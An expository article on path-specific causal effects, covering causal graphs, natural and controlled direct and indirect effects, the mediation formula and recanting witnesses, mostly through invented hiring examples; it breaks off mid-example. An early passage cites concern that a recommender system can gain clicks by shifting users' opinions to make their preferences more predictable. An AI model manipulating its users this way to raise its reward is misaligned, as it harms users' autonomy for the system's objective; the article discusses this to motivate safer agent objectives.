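# Path-specific causal effects in fairness research and in the design of agent objectives

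## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

A path-specific effect is the part of a cause's influence on an outcome that travels along chosen causal paths. The concept comes from causal inference, the study of how to work out the consequences of actions from data and assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the general definition in 2001. Medical and social researchers use the concept to study how a treatment achieves its effect. Researchers on fairness and on AI safety have since adopted it, and the two fields start from questions of the same form.

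Whether a hiring decision is fair can depend on the route by which an applicant's sex affected it. Men and women may differ in their qualifications, in which case a firm that hires on qualifications will hire them at different rates. Alternatively, the person deciding may prefer men. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, notes that discrimination suits depend only on this preference, regardless of any effect sex has on hiring through qualifications.

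The other question concerns recommender systems, the software that picks which posts a user sees. Can such a system be made to seek clicks without seeking them through changes in its users' opinions? Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, worry that a system can do well by making its users' preferences more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they already have. There is some evidence that feeds do move opinions. In an experiment on the social network X, formerly Twitter, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned users at random to a chronological feed or to the platform's algorithmic one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, the switch raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard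 deviations in a conservative direction. (Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and party allegiance did not budge either way.)

In both cases, a cause affects an outcome through more than one path, and the goal is to isolate or block one of them. Defining this precisely takes a few formal concepts, and the hiring case is enough to introduce them all.

### The hiring graph and its equations

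A causal graph is a diagram without cycles in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In a hiring example, the variables are the applicant's sex, $X$; the applicant's qualification, $Z$; and the firm's decision, $Y$. The arrows are $X \to Z$, $Z \to Y$ and $X \to Y$.

A directed path is a chain of arrows that one can follow from tail to head. Two directed paths lead from sex to the decision, the single arrow $X \to Y$ and the path $X \to Z \to Y$, which runs through qualification. Qualification is therefore a mediator, a variable that lies on a causal path between the cause and the outcome. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, so the decision's parents are sex and qualification, and qualification's only parent is sex.

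"Directly" only means "not through any other variable in the graph". If someone added the interviewer's impression of the applicant, the direct arrow from sex to the decision might become a path through that impression. The missing arrows are assumptions too. For example, the graph assumes that family wealth does not affect both whether an applicant has a degree and whether they have a friend in management. A variable that affects both the cause and the outcome under study is called a confounder, and it makes the two correlated even if neither affects the other.

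A variable's role depends on the causal question. If the question is how sex affects the decision, qualification is a mediator, and there is no confounder because no arrow leads into sex. But sex is a confounder when the question is how qualification affects the decision, because it influences both.

The same triangle describes the recommender, with the posts in place of sex, the user's opinion in place of qualification and clicks in place of the decision. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses this graph as a causal influence diagram, with the posts marked as an agent's decision and the clicks as its utility.

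A graph shows who influences whom but not how much. A structural causal model adds that: it has a function for each variable, which computes the variable from its parents and a random noise term. The noise term stands for everything that the model leaves out. Here is an invented firm, with $X = 1$ for a man and $X = 0$ for a woman, and $Y = 1$ for a job offer:

$$Z = 5 + X + \varepsilon_Z$$

$$Y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ Z + X + \varepsilon_Y \geq 7, \ \text{ otherwise } \ Y = 0$$

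Men score one point higher on qualification, perhaps because a training scheme favours them, and the firm gives them another point for being men. The noise terms $\varepsilon_Z$ (talent, schooling) and $\varepsilon_Y$ (the interviewer's mood) are independent, and each takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. A woman gets an offer only if both noise terms equal 1, which happens in one case out of nine. A man gets an offer if their sum is zero or more, which happens in six cases out of nine.

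Assuming that the noise terms are independent rules out hidden confounders like the wealthy family. Everitt and colleagues include this assumption in their definition of a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, use a broader definition without it.

An intervention, written $do(X=x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. In the hiring model, $do(Z=6)$ gives every applicant a score of 6. Sex then no longer affects qualification, because the constant has replaced the equation that linked them, but the firm still adds its point for men. The potential response $Y_x$ is the value $Y$ would take in a given case under $do(X=x)$, where a case is one setting of the noise terms, in effect one applicant on one day. Every applicant has both a $Y_1$ and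 a $Y_0$, the decision as a man and the decision as a woman, but nobody observes more than one of them.

### Seeing and intervening

Bareinboim and colleagues, following Pearl, sort causal questions by three activities: seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns associations, such as how often people with a given trait get hired. Doing concerns what would happen if someone set the trait. An invented dataset in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2018) shows that the answers to these two kinds of question can differ greatly.

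The next example also concerns hiring and uses the same triangular graph, but with a past criminal conviction in place of qualification. Some US states forbid employers to discriminate on conviction history, so the question is whether a conviction affects hiring. Sex is then a confounder. Half of the applicants are men, and 99 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women have a conviction. For 20,000 applicants, Nabi and Shpitser's hiring probabilities give the following results.

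| Group | Applicants | Hiring rate | Hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a conviction | 9,900 | 6% | 594 |
| Women with a conviction | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Men without a conviction | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Women without a conviction | 9,900 | 5% | 495 |

The firm hires 595 of the 10,000 applicants with a conviction, a rate of 0.0595, and 515 of the 10,000 without one, a rate of 0.0515. On these figures, a conviction appears harmless or even slightly helpful. Under an old US guideline, a group's selection rate is suspicious if it is below 80 percent of another group's. These rates would pass, since the lower is about 87 percent of the higher.

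But within each sex, a conviction lowers the chances, from 20 percent to 6 for a man and from 5 percent to 1 for a woman. The totals don't show this because the firm also favours men, and nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, so the two effects roughly cancel.

If an intervention gave all 20,000 applicants a conviction, leaving their sex and the firm's habits unchanged, the firm would hire 6 percent of the 10,000 men and 1 percent of the 10,000 women. That is 700 people, a rate of 0.035. If the intervention instead ensured that nobody had a conviction, the firm would hire 2,000 men and 500 women, a rate of 0.125. An applicant would therefore be more than three and a half times as likely to be hired without a conviction as with one.

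Both calculations average the same hiring rates over the two sexes, and only the weights differ. With $C$ for conviction and $x$ running over the two sexes:

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c) = \sum_x P(Y=1 \mid c, x)\, P(x \mid c)$$

$$P(Y_{C=c}=1) = \sum_x P(Y=1 \mid c, x)\, P(x)$$

The first line weights by the mix of men and women among people with that record, which is 99 to 1. The second weights by the mix in the whole population, which is half and half, because intervening on the conviction doesn't change anyone's sex. Statisticians call the second line the adjustment formula. It uses observational data to calculate what would happen under an intervention, but it works here only because sex is the one confounder and is recorded in the data. Nabi and Shpitser warn that this isn't a general solution, since researchers cannot measure every confounder.

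Researchers who can run an experiment need not measure confounders, because random assignment prevents them from influencing who receives the treatment. In *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment*, Agan and Starr (2017) sent applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City and gave a random half of the applicants a minor felony conviction. Among the 2,655 applications to employers that asked about records, 13.6 percent of those without a conviction and 8.5 percent of those with one received a callback. This is about as close as a real-world study comes to $do(C=c)$, though strictly the experiment intervened on a line in an application form, and a conviction can affect a person's prospects in other ways long before they apply for a job.

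### What would have happened to this applicant

The remaining kind of question, the counterfactual, is about a case whose outcome is already known. For example, if a firm rejected a woman's job application, would it have hired her had she been a man? Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use a bet from an earlier textbook to show how this differs from a question about an intervention. Someone offers you \$10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is as good as calling tails. But given that you called heads and lost, you would have been \$10,000 richer if you had called tails.

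*Causality in the human niche* (2025) sets out Pearl's three-step method for answering the question with a full structural causal model. We update the noise terms using what happened, make the intervention, then recompute the outcome with the updated noise. Suppose the rejected woman at the invented firm had a qualification score of 6. Her $\varepsilon_Z$ must then have been 1. Her $\varepsilon_Y$ must have been 0 or −1, because with a value of 1 she would have had an offer. If we set $X=1$ and keep her noise terms, her score becomes 7 and the firm adds its point for men, so the total is 8 or 7, enough for an offer either way. The firm would therefore certainly have hired her as a man, although it hires only two men in three. That general rate is an average over all men, while the counterfactual concerns someone with her talent on the day she applied.

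The calculation relied on the equations, which are not known in practice, and even a good experiment cannot make up for their absence. Suppose researchers send applications to two more invented firms, with the sex on each assigned at random, and each firm makes offers to half of the men and half of the women. At the first firm, the manager ignores sex and accepts the stronger half of the files. At the second, each file goes at random to one of two managers, one of whom hires every man and no women, while the other hires every woman and no men. The average effect of sex is zero at both firms, and their hiring rates cannot distinguish them, however many applications the researchers send. Yet a woman rejected by the second firm would have been hired if she had been a man, while a woman rejected by the first would still have been rejected.

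Mixtures of the two are also possible. Let $\lambda$ be the share of applicants whom a firm would reject whatever their sex. To reject half of each sex, the firm must also reject a share $0.5-\lambda$ only if they are women and another $0.5-\lambda$ only if they are men. Sex therefore changes the decision for a share $1-2\lambda$ of applicants, which can range from 0 to 1 without changing the experiment's result. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) derives the general formula for two binary variables.

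This limit extends beyond symmetrical examples. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, observational data are not enough to answer every question about interventions, and even interventional data are not enough to answer every question about counterfactuals. Answering the remaining questions requires assumptions about the model's equations. One such assumption is that the noise terms are independent, but this does not always suffice. It was not enough for the two firms with even hiring rates, where the applicant's sex was independent of the noise in the decision.

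Experiments are enough to estimate an average effect, such as that of sex on hiring or of a feed on clicks. Effects along a particular path are harder to estimate. Gauthier and colleagues measured how the algorithmic feed affected engagement and opinions, but their comparison does not show how much of the extra engagement came about because opinions had changed. Answering that requires knowing how much a user would engage with the new feed while holding the opinions the old feed would have left them with. This nests one counterfactual inside another and puts the same user under both feeds at once. Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) point out in *Graphical models for mediation analysis* that no data, experimental or otherwise, ever show that combination.

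## Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Engagement under both feeds at once is a nested counterfactual, meaning a potential response in which one variable takes the value it would have had under a different setting of the cause. Let $A$ be the cause, $M$ the mediator and $Y$ the outcome. For a given case, $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$ is the value the outcome would take if the cause were $a$ but the mediator had the value it would have had under $a'$. Pearl calls $a'$ the reference value because he measures changes from it. If $a$ and $a'$ are the same, $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$ is equal to $Y_a$.

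One more invented firm is enough to work out all the effects that researchers build from these quantities. This time $A=0$ stands for a man and $A=1$ for a woman, so men are the reference, and $M=1$ means that the applicant has a relevant degree. Half of the men have one, but only a quarter of the women. The firm hires with these probabilities:

| | No degree ($M=0$) | Degree ($M=1$) |
|---|---|---|
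| Man ($A=0$) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Woman ($A=1$) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

With or without a degree, a woman's chances are half a man's. Averaged over degrees, the firm hires men at a rate of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40 and women at a rate of 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. One can also combine the firm's treatment of one sex with the degrees of the other, which gives four rates in all:

| | Degrees as among men | Degrees as among women |
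|---|---|---|
| Firm treats applicants as men | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Firm treats applicants as women | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The 0.40 and the 0.15 can be observed in the firm's records. The other two are averages of nested counterfactuals. For example, 0.20 is $E[Y_{1,M_0}]$, the hiring rate if the firm treated all applicants as women but they had the degrees they would have had as men. We can calculate it here by weighting the firm's hiring probabilities for women by men's degree rates, because the noise terms in the model are independent.

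### Total and controlled effects

The total effect is the change in the average outcome when the cause goes from $a'$ to $a$ and the mediator is free to respond:

$$TE = E[Y_a] - E[Y_{a'}]$$

At this firm it is 0.15 − 0.40 = −0.25. An experiment that randomises the cause measures exactly this.

The controlled direct effect is the change in the average outcome when the cause goes from $a'$ to $a$ while an intervention holds everyone's mediator at one value, $m$:

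$$CDE(m) = E[Y_{a,m}] - E[Y_{a',m}]$$

There is one such effect for each value of the mediator. In this example, the effect is −0.1 if nobody has a degree and −0.3 if everybody does. An experiment can also measure these effects if it sets both variables. Nabi and Shpitser mention studies in which researchers sent employers identical résumés under white-sounding and African-American-sounding names. Using identical résumés holds the qualifications fixed, while changing the name changes the race that the employer perceives.

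There is no controlled indirect effect. Holding the degree constant blocks the path through the degree, but the direct path from sex to the decision is a single arrow, with no variable on it to hold constant. Pearl's 2000 textbook therefore treated the notion of an indirect effect as having no operational meaning, and he set out to give it one in a paper the following year.

Pearl opens that paper with a case philosophers had discussed since the 1970s. Doctors suspect a contraceptive pill of causing thrombosis, or blood clots. But the pill also prevents pregnancies, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis. The total effect therefore depends on how many women would otherwise have become pregnant, and in some populations the pill might appear protective. Pearl argues that the direct effect is more useful for science because it reflects a stable biological relationship that doesn't vary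 with marital status and so applies across societies.

### Natural effects

The natural direct effect is the change in the average outcome when the cause goes from $a'$ to $a$ but each individual's mediator stays at the value it would have had under $a'$:

$$NDE = E[Y_{a,M_{a'}}] - E[Y_{a'}]$$

For the firm, this is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. Pearl interprets it as the change in men's hiring if employers were told to treat men's applications as though they came from women. Unlike the controlled effect, it doesn't change which men have degrees.

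The natural indirect effect reverses the roles. It is the change in the average outcome when the cause stays at $a'$ but each individual's mediator moves to the value it would have had under $a$:

$$NIE = E[Y_{a',M_a}] - E[Y_{a'}]$$

This is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10, the change in men's hiring if men had only as many degrees as women do.

The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland defined natural direct and indirect effects in 1992, under other names, and pointed out that experiments cannot in general measure them. In *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation* (2014), Pearl writes that this limitation led researchers to abandon natural effects for nine years, until his 2001 paper gave conditions under which they can be estimated from data.

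In a model like the firm's, the natural direct effect is an average of the controlled direct effects, weighted by the mediator's distribution under the reference value. For the firm, this gives 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.20. If 90 percent of men had degrees, the natural direct effect would be −0.28, even though the firm's behaviour had not changed. This qualifies Pearl's claim about the pill. If the pill's danger to a woman depends on whether she would be pregnant, its natural direct effect will differ between societies with different pregnancy rates. The controlled effects, one for each value of the mediator, stay the same.

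Pearl's next example shows how natural effects can be useful. A drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. A health service that wants to know how much the drug helps patients, given their present habits, needs the total effect. A doctor deciding whether to encourage or discourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at different aspirin doses. A manufacturer considering removing the side effect needs the natural direct effect, which is the drug's benefit when each patient takes the amount of aspirin they would take without the drug, an amount that varies between patients.

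The manufacturer's plan disables one causal path, from the drug to headaches, without fixing the value of any variable. Pearl points out that setting headaches to zero would be a different plan, since people also get headaches for other reasons, and the new drug would not cure those.

### Why the parts do not add up

The firm's two natural effects sum to −0.30, while the total effect is −0.25. The table of four rates shows why. The men's rate of 0.40 becomes the women's 0.15 when the firm's treatment and the degrees are changed one at a time, in either order. Changing treatment first lowers the rate by 0.20, to 0.20, and changing degrees then lowers it by another 0.05. Changing degrees first lowers the rate by 0.10, to 0.30, and changing treatment then lowers it by another 0.15. The two steps add up to the total effect in either order. But the natural direct effect is the first step when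 treatment changes first, and the natural indirect effect is the first step when degrees change first, so these two effects need not add up to the total.

The degrees matter less on the first route because a degree adds 0.4 to a man's chances but only 0.2 to a woman's. Once the firm treats everyone as women, lacking a degree lowers a person's chances by less.

To restore the sum, we need the closing step of a route. Pearl obtains it from the reverse transition, in which the cause goes from $a$ back to $a'$. Going from women to men, the natural indirect effect is 0.20 − 0.15 = +0.05 and the natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.15 = +0.15. With $r$ for the reverse transition, his theorem is

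$$TE = NDE - NIE_r = NIE - NDE_r$$

which gives −0.20 − 0.05 in one case and −0.10 − 0.15 in the other, both −0.25. In a linear model, reversing a transition only flips the sign of each effect, so the natural effects do sum to the total there. This is why researchers who worked with linear equations could take the sum for granted.

The mismatch can be as large as the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin if and only if he is treated, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Treatment therefore cures him. The natural direct effect is zero, because he doesn't recover if we give him the drug but keep his aspirin at its untreated level of zero. If we also assume that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease, the natural indirect effect is zero too, because he doesn't recover if we withhold the drug and give him the aspirin.

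Steen and Vansteelandt describe a finer decomposition, due to the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, that treats the leftover as a separate component called the mediated interaction. At the firm, the direct effect is −0.20, the indirect effect is −0.10 and the mediated interaction is +0.05. For the aspirin patient, the whole cure is mediated interaction. Whether there is a leftover also depends on the scale. The firm's direct effect halves the hiring rate, and its indirect effect multiplies it by three quarters. The total effect multiplies it by three eighths, which is the product of the two, so there is no leftover when the effects are expressed as ratios.

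Many writers define the indirect effect so that the direct and indirect effects always sum to the total. Nabi and Shpitser, like Steen and Vansteelandt, define the natural indirect effect as $E[Y_a] - E[Y_{a,M_{a'}}]$, which is the total effect minus the natural direct effect. Under this definition, the firm's indirect effect is −0.05. Pearl objects that an effect defined as a remainder is redundant, and that it doesn't describe the same direction of change as the direct effect. The choice is partly a matter of convention, but it matters when comparing results, because two papers using different definitions can correctly report indirect effects of −0.10 and −0.05 for the same firm.

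The two numbers are also useful for different practical questions. In Pearl's made-up data, a training programme raises students' chances of passing an exam by 0.46, partly by getting them to do more homework. The natural direct effect is 0.32 and the natural indirect effect is 0.035. So about 30 percent of the gain would disappear if the programme no longer led to more homework, but the extra homework without the programme would produce only about 7 percent of it. At the hiring firm, the first share is smaller than the second. Women having the same degrees as men would remove 0.05 of the 0.25 gap, or 20 percent, if the firm went on favouring men. If the firm did not favour men, the difference in degrees alone would produce a gap of 0.10, or 40 percent of the current one.

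### Effects along any chosen paths

With two mediators, "direct" and "indirect" no longer cover every question. Pearl's general definition works on arrows instead. It takes a set $g$ of arrows that make up the chosen paths, and it amounts to a procedure for each case:

1. Set the cause to the reference value $a'$, compute every variable, and write the values down.
2. Set the cause to the new value $a$ and compute every variable again, in causal order. Along arrows in $g$, use the newly computed value of the parent. Along all other arrows, use the value from step 1.
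3. Subtract the outcome in step 1 from the outcome in step 2.

In symbols, each function $f_i$ gives way to a modified one,

$$f_i^*(pa_i, u; g) = f_i\big(pa_i(g),\ pa_i^*(\bar g),\ u\big)$$

where $pa_i(g)$ are the parents whose arrows into the variable belong to $g$, $pa_i^*(\bar g)$ are the values of the other parents under $a'$, and $u$ is the noise. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the cause in this modified model. Averaging over cases gives the effect for a population.

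Suppose that a firm replaces its yes-or-no decision with a rating. An interviewer gives each applicant a score $W$, with two points for a degree and one point off for being a woman, and the final rating adds another point for the degree:

$$W = 2M - A, \qquad Y = M + W$$

The graph has the same shape as Pearl's example. Three paths lead from sex to the rating: $A \to M \to Y$, $A \to W \to Y$ and $A \to M \to W \to Y$. Suppose an applicant would have a degree as a man but not as a woman. As a man, the applicant scores 2 in the interview and gets a rating of 3. As a woman, the applicant scores −1 and gets a rating of −1, so the total effect is −4.

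To calculate the effect along $A \to M \to W \to Y$, we have the interviewer see an applicant without a degree, because the arrow from $M$ to $W$ is in $g$, but treat the applicant as a man, because the arrow from $A$ to $W$ is not in $g$. The interview score is then 0. The final rating still includes the point for a degree, because the arrow from $M$ to $Y$ is not in $g$. The rating is therefore 1, and the effect along this path is −2. The same procedure gives −1 for each of the other two paths. The three effects sum to the total effect because the equations are linear.

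This calculation treats the applicant as having a degree along some arrows and lacking one along others. *Inference for Causal Path-Specific Effects in Longitudinal Studies with Repeated Treatments* (2026) describes the same feature in a graph with two mediators, where a single counterfactual value of the mediator cannot be used along both paths leading out of it. Such a mediator is called a recanting witness, and it can make an effect impossible to compute from data even though the effect is clearly defined.

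The natural direct and indirect effects are special cases of the general definition. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) describes the natural direct effect as the effect along the arrow from cause to outcome with all other arrows "turned off", and the natural indirect effect as the effect with only that arrow turned off. An arrow that is turned off still transmits the reference value. The paper's example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can lead to pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics. Leaving out the antibiotics' influence on survival means imagining that each patient receives the antibiotics they would have received without AZT, and some patients would still have received some.

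Gong and Zhu (2021), in *Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, propose a different definition. They send the new value along the chosen path and let everything off the path take its natural value instead of a fixed reference value. They also draw fresh noise for the counterfactual variables. As a result, they can compute their effects from data even when there is a recanting witness. But because the noise is fresh, the degree that the interviewer sees and the degree that enters the rating no longer belong to one applicant under two conditions, so the definition cannot describe what would have happened to a particular person.

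### Splitting the cause into parts

According to *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025), a key limitation of natural effects is that nobody can be treated and untreated at once. One response is to imagine the cause as two components that someone could in principle set separately.

Nabi and Shpitser explain the idea with smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. The mediator is lung cancer, which smoke causes and nicotine doesn't, and the outcome is overall health. Then $Y_{a,M_{a'}}$, with $a$ for smoking and $a'$ for not smoking, is the health of someone with a smoker's intake of nicotine and a non-smoker's exposure to smoke. This state is possible, since a person wearing a nicotine patch is in it.

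*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) writes the two components as $A^Y$, which acts on the outcome directly, and $A^M$, which acts on the mediator. The separable direct effect changes $A^Y$ and keeps $A^M$ at some value $a$, and the separable indirect effect does the opposite:

$$SDE(a) = E[Y(A^Y{=}1, A^M{=}a)] - E[Y(A^Y{=}0, A^M{=}a)]$$

$$SIE(a) = E[Y(A^Y{=}a, A^M{=}1)] - E[Y(A^Y{=}a, A^M{=}0)]$$

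The total effect equals both $SDE(0) + SIE(1)$ and $SDE(1) + SIE(0)$. For the hiring firm, these sums correspond to the two routes through the table of four rates. If sex had one component that the firm sees and another that affects education, an experimenter could create groups for all four cells.

Splitting a cause into components gives a nested counterfactual a concrete meaning only if the components exist and each one affects the outcome only through its own path. An experimenter can change the sex a firm perceives by changing the name on an application, but nobody can reassign the sex that has affected the applicant's education over twenty years. The smoking example is also an idealisation, because it assumes that smoke affects health only through lung cancer, when smoke also damages the heart.

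Another response is to use interventional effects, which replace the individual's own mediator value with a random draw from the values that similar people would have under $a'$. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* also covers these effects. Half of the men whom the firm treats as women, chosen at random, would then get degrees. The random draw does not change the averages in the firm's simple graph, but it can in other graphs.

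### The choice of reference value

So far, men have been the reference group. With women as the reference, the total effect is +0.25, the natural direct effect is +0.15 and the natural indirect effect is +0.05. The direct effect's share of the total falls from 80 percent to 60 percent, even though the firm's behavior is the same.

Peña (2023), in *Alternative Measures of Direct and Indirect Effects*, regards this as a defect. Pearl had proposed using the natural indirect effect to predict the hiring gap that would remain if a law forbade employers to ask applicants about their sex. Peña replies that this calculation doesn't really switch off the direct path, because the reference value still travels along it, so the prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of reference. At the firm, the predicted gap would be 0.10 with men as the reference and 0.05 with women.

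Peña's measure of the indirect effect averages the firm's treatment of men and women, weighted by their shares of the applicants. If half the applicants are women, the gap is 0.075. This removes the need for a reference value, but it assumes that a firm that cannot see an applicant's sex will treat everyone according to the average of how it used to treat men and women. It might just as well treat everyone as it used to treat men, in which case 0.10 is the right forecast. Neither the law nor data from before it settles which will happen. Peña accepts that natural effects are informative when the context fixes the reference. For example, a woman who suspects discrimination may want to know whether a man's qualifications would have improved her chances, and for her the reference is "woman".

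*Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reviews population intervention effects, which compare the actual population with one in which everyone has the reference value, along one path or all of them. If half of the firm's applicants are women, it now hires 27.5 percent of all applicants. If the women had the degrees they would have had as men, it would hire 30 percent. Peña considers such measures suitable for harmful exposures like smoking, where the effect of exposing everyone is of no interest.

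In the last of Pearl's cases, a firm is considering a decision and wonders whether to conceal it from a competitor. The value of the concealed decision is its natural direct effect, which excludes the competitor's reaction. The firm might also bluff by making the competitor believe it has carried out the decision when it hasn't. The value of the bluff is the natural indirect effect. Suppose the decision is a price cut, the competitor will cut its own price if it believes the firm has done so, and the firm's profits are as follows:

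| | Competitor keeps its price | Competitor cuts its price |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its price | 10 | 7 |
| Firm cuts its price | 13 | 6 |

With the present price as the reference, a price cut has a total effect of −4 and a natural direct effect of +3. The firm should therefore cut its price if it can keep the cut secret, since the natural direct effect predicts the outcome only in that case. If the firm displayed its prices publicly and still chose by the natural direct effect, it would cut them and lose 4.

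Here too, the reference value can determine which action comes out best. A decision-maker who leaves out the path through the competitor must still assume something about how the competitor behaves. If the firm assumes the price the competitor would charge if the firm made no cut, cutting is better by 3. If it assumes the price the competitor would charge after a cut, keeping its own price is better by 1.

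## When a path-specific effect can be computed from data

The table of profits listed all four combinations of the firm's price and the competitor's. The competitor cuts its price when the firm does and otherwise keeps it, so records would normally contain only two of these combinations. Direct and indirect effects depend on the other two. An effect is identifiable if researchers can compute it from the kind of data available, given the assumptions of the causal model. Identifying a path-specific effect requires assumptions beyond those needed for a total effect.

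### From two worlds to one formula

At the hiring firm, the missing quantity was $E[Y_{1,M_0}]$, the hiring rate if the firm treated applicants as women but they had men's degrees. Sorting people by their mediator value under the reference shows what is missing:

$$E[Y_{a,M_{a'}}] = \sum_m E[Y_{a,m} \mid M_{a'}=m]\; P(M_{a'}=m)$$

An experiment that sets the cause to $a'$ gives the last factor, the share of people with each mediator value. The other factor is the average outcome under $a$ and $m$ among people whose mediator would have been $m$ under $a'$. An experiment that sets the cause to $a$ and the mediator to $m$ gives that average for everyone, but we can't tell which participants belong to this group, because none of them received $a'$.

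Assumptions have to fill the gap. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, list four that suffice, each of which may hold only among people with the same measured background $C$. Three of them rule out unmeasured confounding: between cause and outcome, between cause and mediator, and between mediator and outcome. The fourth is cross-world independence:

$$Y_{a,m} \perp M_{a'} \mid C$$

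The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of". Among people with the same background, knowing what someone's mediator would have been under $a'$ must give no information about their outcome under $a$ and $m$. Nabi and Benkeser also list two routine conditions in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026). Consistency means a person who actually has cause $a$ shows the potential responses for $a$, and positivity means the records contain the combinations of values that the calculation uses.

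Cross-world independence lets us replace the average for the unobservable group with the average for everybody, and the absence of confounding lets us read both factors from records. The result is the mediation formula:

$$E[Y_{a,M_{a'}}] = \sum_c \sum_m E[Y \mid a,m,c]\; P(m \mid a',c)\; P(c)$$

In this formula, $P(c)$ is the distribution of backgrounds in the population. $P(m \mid a',c)$ assigns people of each background the distribution of mediator values found among those who actually have $a'$. $E[Y \mid a,m,c]$ is the average outcome among people of background $c$ who actually have $a$ and mediator value $m$. With no background variables, the formula is the calculation that gave 0.20 for the firm.

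This figure can be wrong even if every possible experiment on sex and degrees supports the model. Suppose that half of the firm's applicants are athletes. Every male athlete gets a degree through a sports scholarship, and no other man gets one. A quarter of female athletes and a quarter of other women have degrees. The firm ignores athletics when it assesses men. Among women, it hires 60 percent of athletes with a degree, 20 percent of athletes without one, and no non-athletes. The hiring rates by sex and degree are the same as before. Within each sex, nothing confounds the degree and the hiring decision, since athletics affects only the degree among men and only the decision among women.

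But the men with degrees are now all athletes. If the firm treated the men as women, it would hire 60 percent of those with degrees and none of those without. The nested rate is therefore 0.30 instead of 0.20, and the natural direct effect is −0.10 instead of −0.20. Researchers who had recorded athletics could include it in $C$ and get the right answer, but those who hadn't thought of it couldn't detect the error from their data. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) makes the general point that randomisation cannot enforce cross-world independence and no experiment can falsify it.

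A structural causal model with independent noise terms excludes such cases by assumption. $M_{a'}$ depends only on $a'$ and the mediator's noise, and $Y_{a,m}$ depends only on $a$, $m$ and the outcome's noise, so the two are independent for every $a$ and $a'$. In the athletics example, both noise terms contain athletics, so they are not independent. Steen and Vansteelandt see the convenience of these models as a sign of how restrictive they are, since they include independence assumptions that no randomised experiment can check.

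### Several mediators

If there are no hidden common causes, researchers can compute the result of an ordinary intervention by multiplying together, for each variable, its probability given its parents, with the cause fixed at $a$ throughout. The edge g-formula allows the value of the cause to differ between factors:

$$P(Y_g = y) = \sum_{v} \prod_{i} P(v_i \mid pa_i,\ A = a_i), \qquad a_i = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } A \to V_i \text{ is in } g \\ a' & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

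Here, $Y_g$ is the outcome when the cause's new value is passed only along the chosen arrows $g$. The product has one factor for every variable except the cause, and $pa_i$ stands for the values of that variable's parents other than the cause. A variable with no arrow from the cause has no $A$ in its factor. The sum runs over all values of the variables other than the cause and the outcome.

With a single mediator, the product has two factors, and the formula reduces to the mediation formula. In the firm that rates its applicants, the degree $M$ and the interview score $W$ both affect the rating. For the path $A \to W \to Y$ alone, the formula gives

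$$E[Y_g] = \sum_{m,w} E[Y \mid m,w]\; P(w \mid a,m)\; P(m \mid a')$$

The applicants have men's degrees, and the interviewer scores them the way women with those degrees are scored. Each applicant's rating is the average rating of real applicants with the same degree and score.

The formula can only switch between $a$ and $a'$ at arrows that leave the cause. Some effects that turn off an arrow further along can be rewritten in this form. When every arrow out of a variable is off, Avin and colleagues turn those arrows back on and turn off the arrows into the variable instead. In their AIDS example, AZT causes headaches, patients take painkillers for the headaches, and the painkillers affect survival. Turning off the arrow from painkillers to survival is equivalent to turning off the arrow from AZT to headaches, because headaches affect survival only through the painkillers.

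The same approach fails for antibiotics because patients take them for pneumonia, which also affects survival directly. Turning off the arrow from AZT to pneumonia would remove AZT's effect through the direct harm of pneumonia as well as its effect through antibiotics. Removing only the antibiotics' influence requires setting pneumonia to its level under AZT on the direct path to survival and to its level without AZT on the path through antibiotics.

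### The recanting witness

Pneumonia is a recanting witness. In general, a variable $W$ is one if it meets three conditions:

1. An included path leads from the cause to $W$.
2. An included path leads from $W$ to the outcome.
3. An excluded path also leads from $W$ to the outcome.

$W$ is called a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes her story, it passes on its new value along one path and its reference value along another. Avin and colleagues proved that if there is a recanting witness, the causal graph and the results of every possible experiment are not enough to determine the effect. If there is none, and no hidden variable influences two or more of the variables in the graph, the effect is identifiable.

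Two small models illustrate the difficulty. In both, $X$ can influence $W$, $M$ copies $W$, and $Y$ is 1 if $W$ equals $M$ and 0 otherwise. The only noise in $W$ is a fair coin flip, $U$. In model 1, $W=U$ regardless of $X$. In model 2, $W=U$ when $X=0$ and $W=1-U$ when $X=1$.

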